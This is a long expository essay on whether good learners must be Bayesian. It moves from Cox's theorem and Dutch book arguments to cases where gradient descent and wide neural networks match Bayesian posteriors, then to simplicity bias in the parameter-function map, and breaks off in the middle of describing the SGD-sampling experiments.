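In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox tried to derive the rules of probability from common-sense requirements on belief. Halpern's *Cox's Theorem Revisited* states them precisely. A reasoner's degree of belief in V given U is a real number, Bel(V|U). Belief in not-V given U must depend only on belief in V given U. Belief in "V and W" given U must depend only on belief in V given U and belief in W given both U and V. Cox concluded that some rescaling turns all these numbers into probabilities. For example, a reasoner who reported the square of every probability would meet these requirements, and taking square roots would recover the probabilities.

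However, the two requirements do not guarantee that beliefs can be rescaled into probabilities. Halpern constructed a counterexample over a finite set of possibilities that satisfies both requirements and has smooth, increasing rules for combining beliefs. The proof needs the rule for "and" to give the same result however one groups three numbers. The requirements guarantee this only for numbers that occur as degrees of belief, and a finite domain has few of those. One can fill the gaps by adding imaginary tosses of a fair coin to the domain, but then the reasoner needs beliefs about events of no interest to anyone. Halpern considers the assumptions behind all the known repairs rather strong. *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017) later reached a conclusion similar to the proof's from different requirements, without filling the gaps or assuming that any two beliefs are comparable.

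Even if we grant its premises, Cox's theorem covers only the conditional beliefs a reasoner holds at one time. It doesn't imply that a reasoner who learns U will adopt Bel(V|U) as its new belief in V, and a theory of learning needs that step.

### Betting against one's own future beliefs

The Dutch book argument is meant to show that any good learner must be Bayesian. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person considers fair but that together lose money whatever happens. *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* (Talbott, 2008) gives a numerical example. Someone thinks that E has probability 0.2 and that S has probability 0.5 if E is true, but would give S a probability of 0.6 after learning E. They pay 2 cents for a bet that returns 10 cents if E is true. They also sell, for 50 cents, a bet that pays a dollar if S is true, with a refund if E is false. If E is true, they then buy a one-dollar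 bet on S at their new fair price of 60 cents.

| Gain in dollars | E false | E and S true | E true, S false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on E | −0.02 | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| Bet on S, sold earlier | 0 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| Bet on S, bought later | none | +0.40 | −0.60 |
| Total | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

The loss disappears if the new probability of S is 0.5, the old conditional probability. But to choose which side of each bet to take, the bookmaker has to know in advance that the person will move up rather than down. *What is conditionalization and why should we do it?* (2019) distinguishes how people actually update from how they plan or are disposed to update. Only people with a known plan or disposition to depart from conditioning face the sure loss.

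The same style of argument may also prove too much, because it would establish Reflection, the principle that one's present probabilities must agree with those one expects to have later. But someone who expects to be drunk tonight, and then certain of driving home safely, should not be certain of it now. In *Diachronic Rationality*, Maher concludes that the betting argument for Reflection is fallacious, but still defends conditioning, arguing instead that it can be irrational to carry out a change of belief that violates Reflection.

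### Decision rules that no other rule beats

Wald's theorem makes no assumptions about beliefs. An unknown parameter θ determines the probabilities of the data, and a decision rule maps data to actions. The risk of a rule at θ is its expected loss if θ is the true value. One rule dominates another if its risk is never higher and is lower for at least one θ. A rule is admissible if no other rule dominates it, and Bayes if it minimizes average risk under some prior on θ.

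Wald (1947), in *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, proved that, under certain conditions, for every rule that is not Bayes there is a Bayes rule whose risk is no larger at any parameter value. *On Experiments* (2025) simplifies the theorem to "admissible if and only if Bayes", but neither direction holds in general. Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser (2021) explain in *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* that admissible rules are always Bayes only under strong compactness and continuity assumptions, and that some Bayes rules are inadmissible. Their version of the theorem needs no such assumptions, but it allows priors that give some parameter values infinitesimal probability.

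The coin shows that a rule can be Bayes for some prior without that prior justifying it. Suppose we estimate θ from ten tosses under squared error loss. The fraction of heads is admissible, and it is Bayes, but only for priors under which the coin either always lands heads or always lands tails. Under such a prior a mixed result is impossible, so any estimate after one is equally acceptable. Reporting the fraction of tails after any mixed result is therefore also a Bayes rule for that prior, even though it is inadmissible because the fraction of heads dominates it. So the standard frequentist estimate does have a prior, but any mixed sequence refutes that prior, and it gives no reason to prefer the estimate to its opposite.

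### Priors implied by predictions

A sequence of observations is exchangeable for a forecaster if reordering the observations never changes the probability of the sequence. De Finetti's theorem, as Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, present it, implies that a forecaster with an infinite exchangeable sequence of coin tosses has exactly one implied prior π over θ, with

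P(a particular sequence with h heads and t tails) = ∫ θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ dπ(θ).

The rule (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2) gives the probability that the next toss is heads, with no explicit prior. Under this rule, the sequence heads, heads, tails has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and heads, tails, heads has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12. Averaging θ²(1 − θ) under a uniform prior also gives 1/12. A forecaster who only announced the rule's predictions would be committed to that prior. Fortini and Petrone call this "Bayesian learning without the prior".

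De Finetti's result comes closest to what a next-word predictor does, but it has two restrictive premises, one of which is that the sequence is infinite. If someone draws both balls from an urn that holds one red and one white, the two orders are equally probable, so the draws are exchangeable. Yet any mixture of coins gives some probability to two reds or two whites, which are both impossible here. The discrepancy is small for the first draws from a large urn, and *Online Learning in the Random Order Model* (2025) notes that it grows roughly in proportion to the fraction of the urn drawn.

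The other premise is exchangeability, the judgement that order carries no information. That judgement is false for ordinary text, and *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016) says de Finetti did not regard exchangeability as a postulate of rationality. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) reports that language models generally violate the identities of exact Bayesian prediction even on data where order should not matter. Related theorems cover some ordered data. One assumes that the probability of a sequence depends only on its first symbol and on how often each symbol follows each other symbol, and the implied prior is then over tables of transition probabilities.

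### A coherent forecaster who never learns

A forecaster who gives heads a probability of one half on every toss, even after a thousand heads in a row, satisfies all four theorems but learns nothing. These forecasts obey the probability rules and follow from conditioning, so no Dutch book is possible. As an estimate of θ, the constant one half is admissible, because no other rule has zero error when the coin is fair. The forecasts are also exchangeable, and their implied prior puts all its weight on θ = 1/2.

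Being Bayesian is not enough to make a learner good. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that no prior suits every problem, so coherence can't select a good one. *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* argues that Wald's theorem only identifies local optima. A rule may be slightly worse than some other rule in every case and still be far better than most Bayes rules.

The essay favors guarantees from online learning, where a forecaster hears from many advisers before each prediction and tries to do almost as well overall as the best of them. For log loss, Bayesian updating achieves this. If each of N advisers starts with a prior weight of 1/N, the weighted average assigns the whole sequence at least 1/N of the probability that the best adviser gave it, so its total loss is at most ln N higher. With a billion advisers that is about 21 nats, however long the sequence. The bound holds for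 any data, even if none of the advisers is right. This seems a better argument for Bayesian updating than any of the four theorems, but it is an argument from performance, and other measures of error lead to other update rules.

### Fitting a prior afterwards

At most, the theorems show that a good learner behaves as if it were Bayesian, which even a lookup table can do. This claim can also be empty, because the theorems only require that some prior exists.

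Suppose a system sees nine heads and one tail and gives heads a probability of 0.3 on the next toss. A Bayesian whose prior was equivalent to 6 earlier heads and 34 earlier tails would give the same probability, since 15/50 = 0.3, even though it looks like a failure to learn. BayesBench found that larger language models systematically overshoot, which also counts against a uniform prior, but a prior that favours heavily biased coins would push forecasts towards 0 or 1 too.

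The claim that any good learner must be Bayesian excludes almost nothing if there is no limit on the hypotheses. Fortini and Petrone recall a theorem that any complete set of rules for predicting the next observation defines a unique probability distribution over whole sequences. Each forecast is then that distribution's conditional probability given the past. Every language model with fixed weights is Bayesian in this sense, even one trained on random characters, because it updates a prior that assigns probability 1 to its own distribution. A model can still give incoherent answers when asked about the same event in several ways, as GPT-4 did.

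A participant in *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma* makes the same complaint about neural networks. When another participant describes SGD's preference for some solutions as Bayes' rule under another name, the first asks "What's the prior?" and argues that an inductive bias need not be a prior distribution.

Predictions may also not be enough to identify the prior. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, give an example with two unknown coefficients. One prior is a bell curve and the other puts much of its weight near zero. After one observation, the two posteriors have different shapes but the same mean, so they give the same point predictions.

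### The cost of exact updating

Exact updating requires only two counters, one for heads and one for tails, when the prior over a coin's bias is uniform. Richer sets of hypotheses seldom allow this shortcut. Five yes-or-no features describe 32 possible objects, and there are about 4.3 billion ways to label those objects yes or no. With six features, there are about 18 billion billion labellings. A learner with an arbitrary prior over these labellings would have to keep track of every one that the data had not yet excluded.

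The statistician Radford Neal, commenting on the same dialogue, says that some Bayesian methods outperform the alternatives on small and moderate problems, but that even a close approximation to Bayesian inference is very difficult to compute for large image or language models. Because the theorems do not account for computation, they do not show that a learner with limited computing power should use it to become more coherent.

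### Hypotheses that nobody has supplied

Conditioning on E replaces each probability P(A) with P(A and E)/P(E). Wu points out in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) that this only redistributes probability over events already in the domain. It can't add an event or give one a meaning. A learner whose only hypotheses are single coins of fixed bias could never discover the swap on every tenth toss in the two-coin example, because that pattern has no prior probability for the evidence to raise.

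The obvious reply is to start with a language rich enough to express hypotheses that the learner has not yet considered. Wu thinks the strongest example is a model by Noah Goodman, Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum, which begins with logical resources and a symbol that has no meaning. The laws the model learns give that symbol the role of an intervention, an action that changes a causal system from outside. Wu accepts this as genuine learning, but notes that the model also relies on ready-made detectors for its perceptual input. Other Bayesian frameworks allow new hypotheses to be added during learning. Wu therefore concludes only that updating alone does not explain where hypotheses come from, and allows that a Bayesian theory with further machinery might.

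The formal problem is milder for a neural network, since the architecture fixes in advance which functions the weights can express. But SGD visits very few of those functions, so training may never compare a given one with the others.

### Claims that could fail

Most Bayesians accept that exact updating is out of reach and treat it as a standard. One participant in the dialogue calls it the best a reasoner can do without limits on computation, proof or self-reflection, and thinks limited reasoners should look for ways to get its benefits with fewer resources. This is a form of bounded rationality, the study of how to reason well with scarce resources. A reply to the frequentist essay makes the stronger claim that whenever a frequentist algorithm works, there should be a Bayesian explanation of why. This deals with the difficulty of computing exact updates, but it makes the emptiness worse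 unless something restricts which explanations are allowed.

Approximate Bayesian inference gives the reply more content. Wu describes a psychological model in which remembered examples serve as samples from the prior, and their similarity to the present case serves as the likelihood. Averaging the examples, weighted by similarity, approximates the posterior predictive without any list of hypotheses. According to *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization*, a model whose forecasts stay close to a Bayesian's in KL divergence can have nearly the same total log loss even though it fails exact tests of coherence.

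Rational analysis, a method from cognitive science, restricts the researcher's choice of prior. The researcher identifies the problem the learner faces, takes the prior from the learner's environment, and only then compares the ideal answers with the learner's behaviour. Aswadi and colleagues could do this exactly because they made the environment. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences of ones and zeros, drawing the probability of a one uniformly between 0 and 1 for each sequence. They then used the network to generate many long sequences and recorded the fraction of ones in each. Without a prompt, the fractions should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. After a prompt with 5 ones and 27 zeros, they should follow a particular curve with a mean of about 0.18. Either prediction could have failed, but both were close to the results.

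The claim that a learner is Bayesian needs a prior chosen independently of the behaviour it is meant to explain, and predictions about the behaviour that matters. Wu constructs two systems that must learn from one example whether to copy an input bit or flip it. Both report the correct posterior, but one does not use it and always copies the bit. That system is wrong whenever flipping is required, and tests of the probabilities it reports would never reveal the error.

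The transformer's success at learning from a prompt does not show that gradient training updates a distribution over the weights. Testing that claim would require fixing a prior before training, perhaps based on the distribution of the random starting weights, and using it to predict the trained network's outputs on inputs outside its training set.

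## Cases where gradient descent and Bayesian updating coincide exactly

Programmers start training most networks from random weights, and the distribution they draw those weights from is a candidate for a prior. If training is a Bayesian update of that prior, many copies trained from different random starts should end with weights distributed as the posterior. This can be exactly true for a model that is linear in its weights and fitted by squared error.

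### Two weights and one observation

Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the two weights have independent standard normal priors (mean 0, variance 1). One noiseless observation gives an output of 2 at x = (1, 1), so the weights sum to 2.

Under this prior, the sum of the weights and their difference, d = w₁ − w₂, are independent, so d keeps its prior mean of 0 and variance of 2 after we learn the sum. Since the sum is 2, w₁ = 1 + d/2 and w₂ = 1 − d/2. The posterior mean is therefore (1, 1), each weight has variance 1/2, and their covariance is −1/2. The posterior covariance matrix is I − xxᵀ/2.

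Gradient descent on the loss ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)² arrives at the same distribution if the starting weights are drawn at random from the prior. The slope of the loss is w₁ + w₂ − 2 for both weights, so every step adds the same amount to each and their difference never changes. With a step size of 0.1, a run that starts at (0.7, −0.5) moves first to (0.88, −0.32). The gap between the sum and 2 shrinks by a fifth at each step, and the weights approach (1.6, 0.4). Over random starts, the final difference has mean 0 and variance 2, as in the posterior, so the final weights are an exact posterior sample. A run that starts at zero ends at (1, 1), the posterior mean.

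One run gives one sample, which doesn't show how uncertain the prediction is, but the spread of predictions across an ensemble of many runs does. At the input (1, 1), every member of the ensemble predicts 2. At (1, 0), the predictions have variance 1/2, and at (1, −1) they vary as much as they did before training.

Alexander Matthews, Jiri Hron, Richard Turner and Zoubin Ghahramani presented the general result, under the name "sample-then-optimize", at the 2017 NIPS workshop *Advances in Approximate Bayesian Inference*. In *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (2020), Lyle, Schut and colleagues state the result for noiseless linear regression with more parameters than data points, trained to convergence.

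Exact agreement also requires the starting distribution to match how training moves the weights. Suppose w₁ has a prior variance of 4 and w₂ still has 1. A Bayesian attributes more of the sum to the weight that was more uncertain, so the posterior mean is (1.6, 0.4). Gradient descent still moves both weights equally and ends at (1, 1) on average. Its variance for w₁ is also wrong, at 1.25 instead of 0.8. Making each weight's step size proportional to its prior variance would restore the agreement.

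Lyle and colleagues used sample-then-optimise to connect training speed with the marginal likelihood. As with the coin forecasts, multiplying the probabilities a model gives to each successive data point yields its marginal likelihood, so the marginal likelihood is high if the model predicts new points well after seeing only a few. For a linear model, one can train on growing subsets of the data, add up the losses on each next point, and obtain a lower bound on the logarithm of the marginal likelihood. A similar sum predicted the test accuracy of deep networks trained by SGD, but Lyle and colleagues only conjecture that the same mechanism explains this result.

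### Weight decay, noisy data and early stopping

Real observations are usually noisy, and training usually includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. For plain gradient descent, this is the same as adding a penalty on the squared weights to the loss. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) describes the Bayesian interpretation, in which the penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on zero and squared error to a Gaussian likelihood. Minimising the sum of the penalty and the squared error gives the most probable weights under the posterior, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Statisticians call the linear version ridge regression.

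If the observation in the two-weight example has noise of variance 1, the MAP estimate is (2/3, 2/3). For a linear model with Gaussian noise, this is also the posterior mean. Weight decay brings in the prior, but it also gives the penalised loss a single minimum. Every run ends there wherever it starts, so a random start no longer produces a posterior sample.

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, restore the randomness by adding fresh noise to the observed outputs and penalising the distance from a random draw from the prior instead of the distance from zero. For a linear model with Gaussian noise, the minimum is then an exact posterior sample. Both changes are necessary. In the example, the posterior variance of w₁ + w₂ is 2/3, but moving the centre of the penalty without perturbing the observation gives 2/9, which is overconfident.

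The idea predates its use in machine learning, and an equivalent formula appears in a 1978 book on geostatistics as "Matheron's rule". Antorán, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace*, applied the method to an image classifier with 11 million parameters. They trained the network in the ordinary way, then replaced it with a linear approximation around the trained weights and drew samples for the approximation. The inference concerns this approximation and played no part in training the network.

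Early stopping, which ends training before the loss reaches its minimum, resembles ridge regression. In a linear model, training from zero fits each direction in the data separately. Let s be the average squared size of the inputs along one direction. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, compare the fraction of the full least-squares fit that each method reaches along it:

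ridge with penalty λ: s/(s + λ)  gradient descent stopped at time t: 1 − exp(−ts)

Time here means the number of steps multiplied by a very small step size. Ridge regression and gradient descent both fit high-variance directions first, but no stopping time reproduces a given ridge penalty in all directions. With λ = 1 and s = 2, as in the example, ridge reaches 2/3 of the full fit, and gradient descent reaches the same point at t = 0.55. In a direction with s = 0.5, ridge reaches 0.33 of the full fit, but gradient descent reaches only 0.24 by that time.

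Ali and colleagues prove that stopping gradient descent at time t = 1/λ gives weights whose expected squared error is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with penalty λ. When both methods are tuned optimally and the error is averaged over a prior that treats all directions alike, the ratio is at most 1.22. If that prior and the noise are Gaussian, optimally tuned ridge is the Bayes estimator, so gradient descent stopped at the best time has an average error at most 22% above the lowest any method could achieve.

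Changing the ridge penalty can make the correspondence exact. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova, 2024) shows that for generic data and almost any schedule of step sizes, the stopped weights exactly solve a ridge problem with different penalties in different directions. In Ali and colleagues' version, the penalty along a direction is s/(exp(ts) − 1), where s depends on the inputs and t is training time, so the penalty falls as training continues. A Bayesian would need to know when training would stop to choose this prior, so the approximate match with ordinary ridge is more informative.

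### Infinitely wide networks

The linear results extend to neural networks in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers. A network's output is a sum of contributions from the units in its last hidden layer. If the weights are random and suitably scaled, the outputs at any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian as the number of units grows. A distribution over functions with this property is a Gaussian process, and its kernel K(x, x′) gives the covariance between the outputs at x and x′. Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020) proved in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks* that the exact posterior of a wide network also converges to the Gaussian-process posterior, which is therefore the right standard of comparison.

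For one noiseless training example, with output y at input x₁, a posterior sample comes from a prior draw f₀ by a simple correction:

f(x) = f₀(x) + [K(x, x₁)/K(x₁, x₁)] × (y − f₀(x₁))

With one training example, the error at x₁ disappears, and outputs elsewhere change in proportion to their covariance with the output at x₁. With more examples, the ratio of covariance to variance becomes a product of matrices.

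Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) showed in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that, in the infinite-width limit, a network trained by gradient descent behaves as if it were linear in its weights around their starting values. When a training step corrects an error at x′, the output at x changes in proportion to the neural tangent kernel Θ(x, x′). This kernel is the sum, over all weights, of the sensitivity of f(x) to each weight times the sensitivity of f(x′) to the same weight. In this limit Θ stays constant during training, and under squared error the formula above, with Θ in place of K, gives the trained network's output.

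The starting functions therefore vary according to K, while training corrects them according to Θ. This is the problem of the two weights with unequal prior variances. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) traces the mismatch to the layers before the last. K equals the part of Θ that comes from the last layer's weights. Training the earlier layers also changes the outputs, but the initial function contains no corresponding random term. Unless Θ is a multiple of K, the trained networks do not follow a Gaussian-process posterior.

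He and colleagues add the missing variation by giving each network in an ensemble an extra random function, with covariance Θ − K, that training does not change. The initial functions then have covariance Θ, and each trained network is an exact posterior sample in the infinite-width limit. However, the prior is a Gaussian process with kernel Θ, not the one defined by the original random weights. Training only the last layer gives samples from the posterior under that original prior, but leaves the earlier layers at their random initial values.

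The table shows how large the differences are in a simple case. The network has one infinitely wide hidden layer, with standard normal weights and no bias terms. Each hidden unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The only training example has an input of length one and an output of 1. The predictions are for a second input of length one, at right angles to the first.

| Procedure | Mean prediction | Variance |
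|---|---|---|
| Posterior of the network's own Gaussian process (training the last layer only) | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary training of all layers | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Training of all layers with the added random function | 0.16 | 0.97 |

Ordinary training gives a mean that matches one of the two posteriors, but its variance matches neither. The larger variance in the last row is consistent with He and colleagues' proof that their corrected ensembles make more conservative predictions than standard ones.

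*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows another way to obtain the same posterior. In random network distillation, one network learns to match the outputs of a second, fixed random network on the training inputs, and its remaining error on a new input measures how novel that input is. In the infinite-width limit, the expected squared error is proportional to the variance of an ordinary ensemble. If the fixed network is specially constructed, the errors instead have the same distribution as the posterior's deviations from its mean.

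All of this assumes squared error, while classifiers and language models normally use cross-entropy. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) shows that with cross-entropy and a penalty on the weights, each infinitely wide trained network is a MAP estimate whose prior mean depends on its own random start. The spread of these estimates differs from Bayesian uncertainty. An extreme case is the one-parameter coin network trained without a penalty. After five heads in five tosses, gradient descent pushes the probability of heads towards 1 from every start, whereas a Bayesian with a uniform prior forecasts 6/7.

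### Reading a single step as an update

Another group of results applies to networks of any width, by comparing one training step with one Bayesian update. Balsubramani (2026), in *Exact information accounting for SGD methods*, starts from a Gaussian belief about the weights, centred on their current values θ with covariance Σ. If g is the gradient of the loss at θ, multiply the belief's density by exp(−ηg·θ′) at every possible setting θ′ and rescale. With one weight and variance s², completing the square gives

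−(θ′ − θ)²/2s² − ηgθ′ = −(θ′ − (θ − ηs²g))²/2s² + constant.

The new belief has the same variance and is centred on θ − ηs²g, which is the result of a gradient step of size ηs². In general, SGD is the recursion for the mean of this belief.

The identity is exact, but it would hold for any vector g. The factor exp(−ηg·θ′) uses only the slope of the loss at the current weights and is not the probability of the data under θ′. Because the exponent is linear in θ′, the covariance never changes, so the belief remains as uncertain as it was at the start, however many examples are used.

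When a fixed quantity is measured repeatedly and the prior and the noise both have variance 1, the Bayesian estimate after n measurements has variance 1/(n + 1). The nth measurement moves the estimate by 1/(n + 1) of the difference between the measurement and the previous estimate. SGD with a constant step of 0.1 always moves its estimate by a tenth of the difference, so the estimate keeps fluctuating, with a variance of about 0.05.

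A constant step is the right Bayesian response when the quantity itself drifts randomly between measurements. If each drift has variance 1/90, each measurement removes as much uncertainty as the drift adds, and the exact update moves the estimate by a tenth of the discrepancy every time. Balsubramani gives a general version, in which added noise restores the covariance after each update. SGD can therefore follow Bayes' rule at every step for a learner who believes the quantity is drifting, even when the data come from a fixed source.

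The mathematician Yann Ollivier proved an equivalence that includes the shrinking uncertainty as well as the estimate. It involves the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a quantity through noisy measurements, which updates both a mean and a covariance. The extended Kalman filter handles nonlinear models by linearising them at the current estimate. Ollivier showed that for a fixed parameter and a broad family of noise distributions, the extended filter is identical at every step to online natural gradient descent. Natural gradient descent multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how strongly each change in the parameters alters the model's predicted probabilities. The equivalence is specific to natural gradient descent, and for a nonlinear network the extended filter only approximates the posterior. The filter also needs a lot of memory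 and computation, since a network with a million weights needs a covariance matrix with a trillion entries.

Mohammad Emtiyaz Khan and Håvard Rue's Bayesian learning rule is more general and includes ridge regression as one instance. The exact posterior is the distribution q that minimises the total loss averaged over q plus the divergence of q from the prior. The rule minimises the same sum by natural gradient descent, but only within a chosen family of distributions. It becomes ordinary gradient descent if q is a Gaussian with fixed covariance and one replaces the average gradient over q with the gradient at its mean. These two gradients are equal for a quadratic loss, but for a neural network the replacement discards the averaging over nearby weights, which is the main thing a distribution would have contributed.

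These results seem more useful for designing and analysing optimisers than as evidence that existing ones perform inference. Balsubramani says the equality underlying the analysis is classical and the interpretation of its terms is new. With a prior that is independent of the data and treats all directions alike, the generalisation guarantee from the analysis is vacuous for large networks unless the curvature of the loss is nearly the same across all parameters.

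### Replacing a weight with a product

The match in the two-weight example fails if we replace w₁ with a product uv and give u, v and w₂ independent standard normal priors. The model then predicts uvx₁ + w₂x₂, which can represent the same functions as before, and the observation becomes uv + w₂ = 2.

If u, v and w₂ all start at zero, u and v never move, because the gradient for each is proportional to the other. Gradient descent ends with uv = 0 and w₂ = 2, whereas the posterior mean of uv is about 0.83. At the input (1, 0), the trained model therefore predicts 0, while averaging over the posterior gives about 0.83.

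Starting from random weights does not restore the match. With very small steps, training changes u² and v² by equal amounts, so u² − v² keeps its starting value. Its variance over many runs therefore stays at 4, while its variance under the posterior is about 5.1. Training also left the difference of the weights unchanged in the linear model, but there the data carried no information about that difference, whereas here they are informative about u² − v².

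The tangent kernel also stops being constant. At the input (1, 1) it equals 1 + u² + v², which changes during training, so the outcome depends heavily on the scale of the initial weights. If w₂ starts at zero, training ends with uv ≈ 0.30 when u and v both start at 0.1, and with uv ≈ 1.73 when they both start at 1.

Any network with more than one layer multiplies weights in this way. The infinite-width limit avoids the problem because each weight moves so little that the kernel stays fixed. Lee and colleagues found that the linear approximation also predicted the outputs of some practically sized networks very well. In the limit, however, hidden units respond to inputs after training almost exactly as they did at random initialisation. Zanger and colleagues note that the outputs of such a network are statistically independent even though they share all their hidden layers. Learning one task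 therefore could not produce representations that help with another.

When training changes the hidden units' responses, a process called feature learning, the kernel comes to depend on the data. One can still compute a tangent kernel from the trained weights and use it in a Gaussian process, as *Faithful Uncertainties in ML-Based Inverse Problems* (2026) does at two later stages of training. But the same data then both shape the prior and update it, whereas the kernel from initialisation is independent of the data.

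A network can learn features and still end up with weights distributed as a Bayesian posterior if the training procedure is changed. Bauer, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs*, scale the weights so that hidden representations change even in very wide networks. They train with weight decay and add independent Gaussian noise to every step. After long enough training, the weights follow a posterior with a Gaussian prior, and the representations they measured in trained networks approached the theory's predictions as width increased. The final distribution is a posterior because of the added noise, whereas ordinary training has only the noise from choosing random batches.

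## Does training favour functions that fill more of parameter space?

Ordinary training does not leave the weights of a multi-layer network distributed as a posterior. Predictions, however, depend only on the function that the weights produce, and the functions could follow a posterior approximately even if the weights do not. The usual argument for this has two premises:

- Simple functions occupy far more of parameter space than complicated ones.
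- Among the functions that fit the training data, training ends at each one roughly in proportion to the space it occupies.

If both are true, a trained network behaves like a random draw from a posterior whose prior favours simplicity. That would explain why networks have a soft preference for simple solutions even though nobody specified one.

### A prior over functions

The argument relies on the parameter-function map, which takes each setting of a network's parameters to the function it produces. Consider a single unit with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 1 for yes or 0 for no. The unit answers yes when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive. The inputs have four possible combinations, so there are 16 possible functions, and the share of parameter space each one fills can be calculated exactly using geometry. If w₁, w₂ and b are independent standard normal draws, the shares are as follows.

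| Function | Share of parameter space |
|---|---|
| Always yes; always no | 27.7% each |
| Copy one input, or reverse it (4 functions) | 4.8% each |
| Yes to exactly one or exactly three of the four inputs (8 functions) | 1.5% to 4.2% each |
| Yes when the inputs differ; yes when they agree | 0 |

The two constant functions take up more than half of the space. The two functions that compare the inputs take up none of it, because a single unit cannot compute them.

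Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, define three probabilities that make the argument testable:

- **P(f)**, the prior, is the probability that randomly drawn parameters produce the function f.
- **P_B(f|S)**, the posterior, is the probability of f if one draws parameters at random and keeps only those that fit the training set S.
- **P_SGD(f|S)** is the fraction of training runs, each from a new random start, that end at f after fitting S.

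Suppose that to fit S, the unit must answer no when both inputs are no, and yes when both are yes. Only four functions fit: copy x₁, copy x₂, "x₁ or x₂", and "x₁ and x₂". Together they had 15.2% of the prior, which is the marginal likelihood P(S). Dividing each share by this total gives posterior probabilities of 31.5% for each copying function, 27% for "or" and 10% for "and". The data rule functions out but do not change the relative probabilities of those that remain, so any difference in probability among the fitting functions comes from the prior. The volume argument needs P_SGD to be close to P_B and the prior to be steep enough to matter.

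### How steep the prior is

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured the prior of a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units. The network has 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Some functions came up repeatedly in samples of up to ten billion random parameter settings, which would almost certainly not happen if all functions were equally likely. Their frequencies closely followed a rule in which the most common function has a probability of about 1.1%, the second has half that, the third has a third of it, and so on. Extrapolating the rule to all the functions gives probabilities that span 39 orders of magnitude.

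All the high-probability functions also had low complexity. Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function as a string of 128 answers and measured its complexity with a method used in file compression, which counts how much of the string repeats earlier patterns. Other measures, such as the length of the shortest logical formula for the function, gave similar correlations between complexity and probability.

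Part of the reason is that a simple function leaves more of the parameters free. If a function requires 20 bits of the parameters to have particular values and works whatever the others are, it occupies 2⁻²⁰ of the space, and each additional bit it needs halves its share. Valle Pérez and colleagues use a more general result. For a simple map with many inputs per output, the probability of an output f is at most 2^(−aK(f) + b), where K(f) estimates the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b depend only on the map. This upper limit does not prove that a given map is biased, but it does mean that any function with a large share has to be simple.

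Some architectures lack this bias. *Neural Redshift* (2024) reports that random networks that fit the training data also predict well if they have an ordinary architecture, but not if they have one designed to have no bias towards simple functions. The distribution of the random weights can matter too. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that several choices of distribution made little difference, but *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes later work in which networks in a "chaotic" regime had a weaker bias and generalised worse.

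A steep prior is useful only if the function to be learned is simple. In the network with seven inputs, error on new cases rose with the complexity of the target function, and the network generalised poorly when the target was random. Pakman and colleagues therefore object to a common shorthand, the "volume hypothesis", which says that solutions fill more of the space if they generalise well. Whether a function generalises well depends on the correct answers to new cases, which have no effect on the volume it occupies. Reversing all the correct answers outside the training set would leave the volumes unchanged but make the largest solutions the worst.

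For a learner that really does sample from P_B(f|S), a steep prior gives a guarantee of the PAC-Bayes kind. The divergence from prior to posterior is ln(1/P(S)), and with probability at least 1 − δ the error ε on new cases satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

where m is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a marginal likelihood of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ bounds the error at 9.6%. Random yes-or-no labels have an average marginal likelihood of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which gives a bound of about 50%, the error rate of guessing. To apply the bound to ordinary training, Valle Pérez and colleagues had to assume that SGD samples the settings with zero training error "close to uniformly".

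### A million training runs

Mingard and colleagues tested that assumption by training the same network many times. In most experiments, they used a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units and trained it on 10,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, labelled as even or odd. They could not compare functions on all possible images, so they defined a function by the labels it gives to 100 test images, which leaves 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, functions that fit the training data. Each run started from new random weights and stopped as soon as the network classified every training image correctly. They did between 10,000 and a million runs per experiment and counted how often each labelling of the test images appeared.

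They could not obtain the posterior by drawing random weights, because hardly any would fit 10,000 labels. Instead, they drew a million samples from the posterior of the Gaussian process that describes the same architecture with infinitely wide layers.

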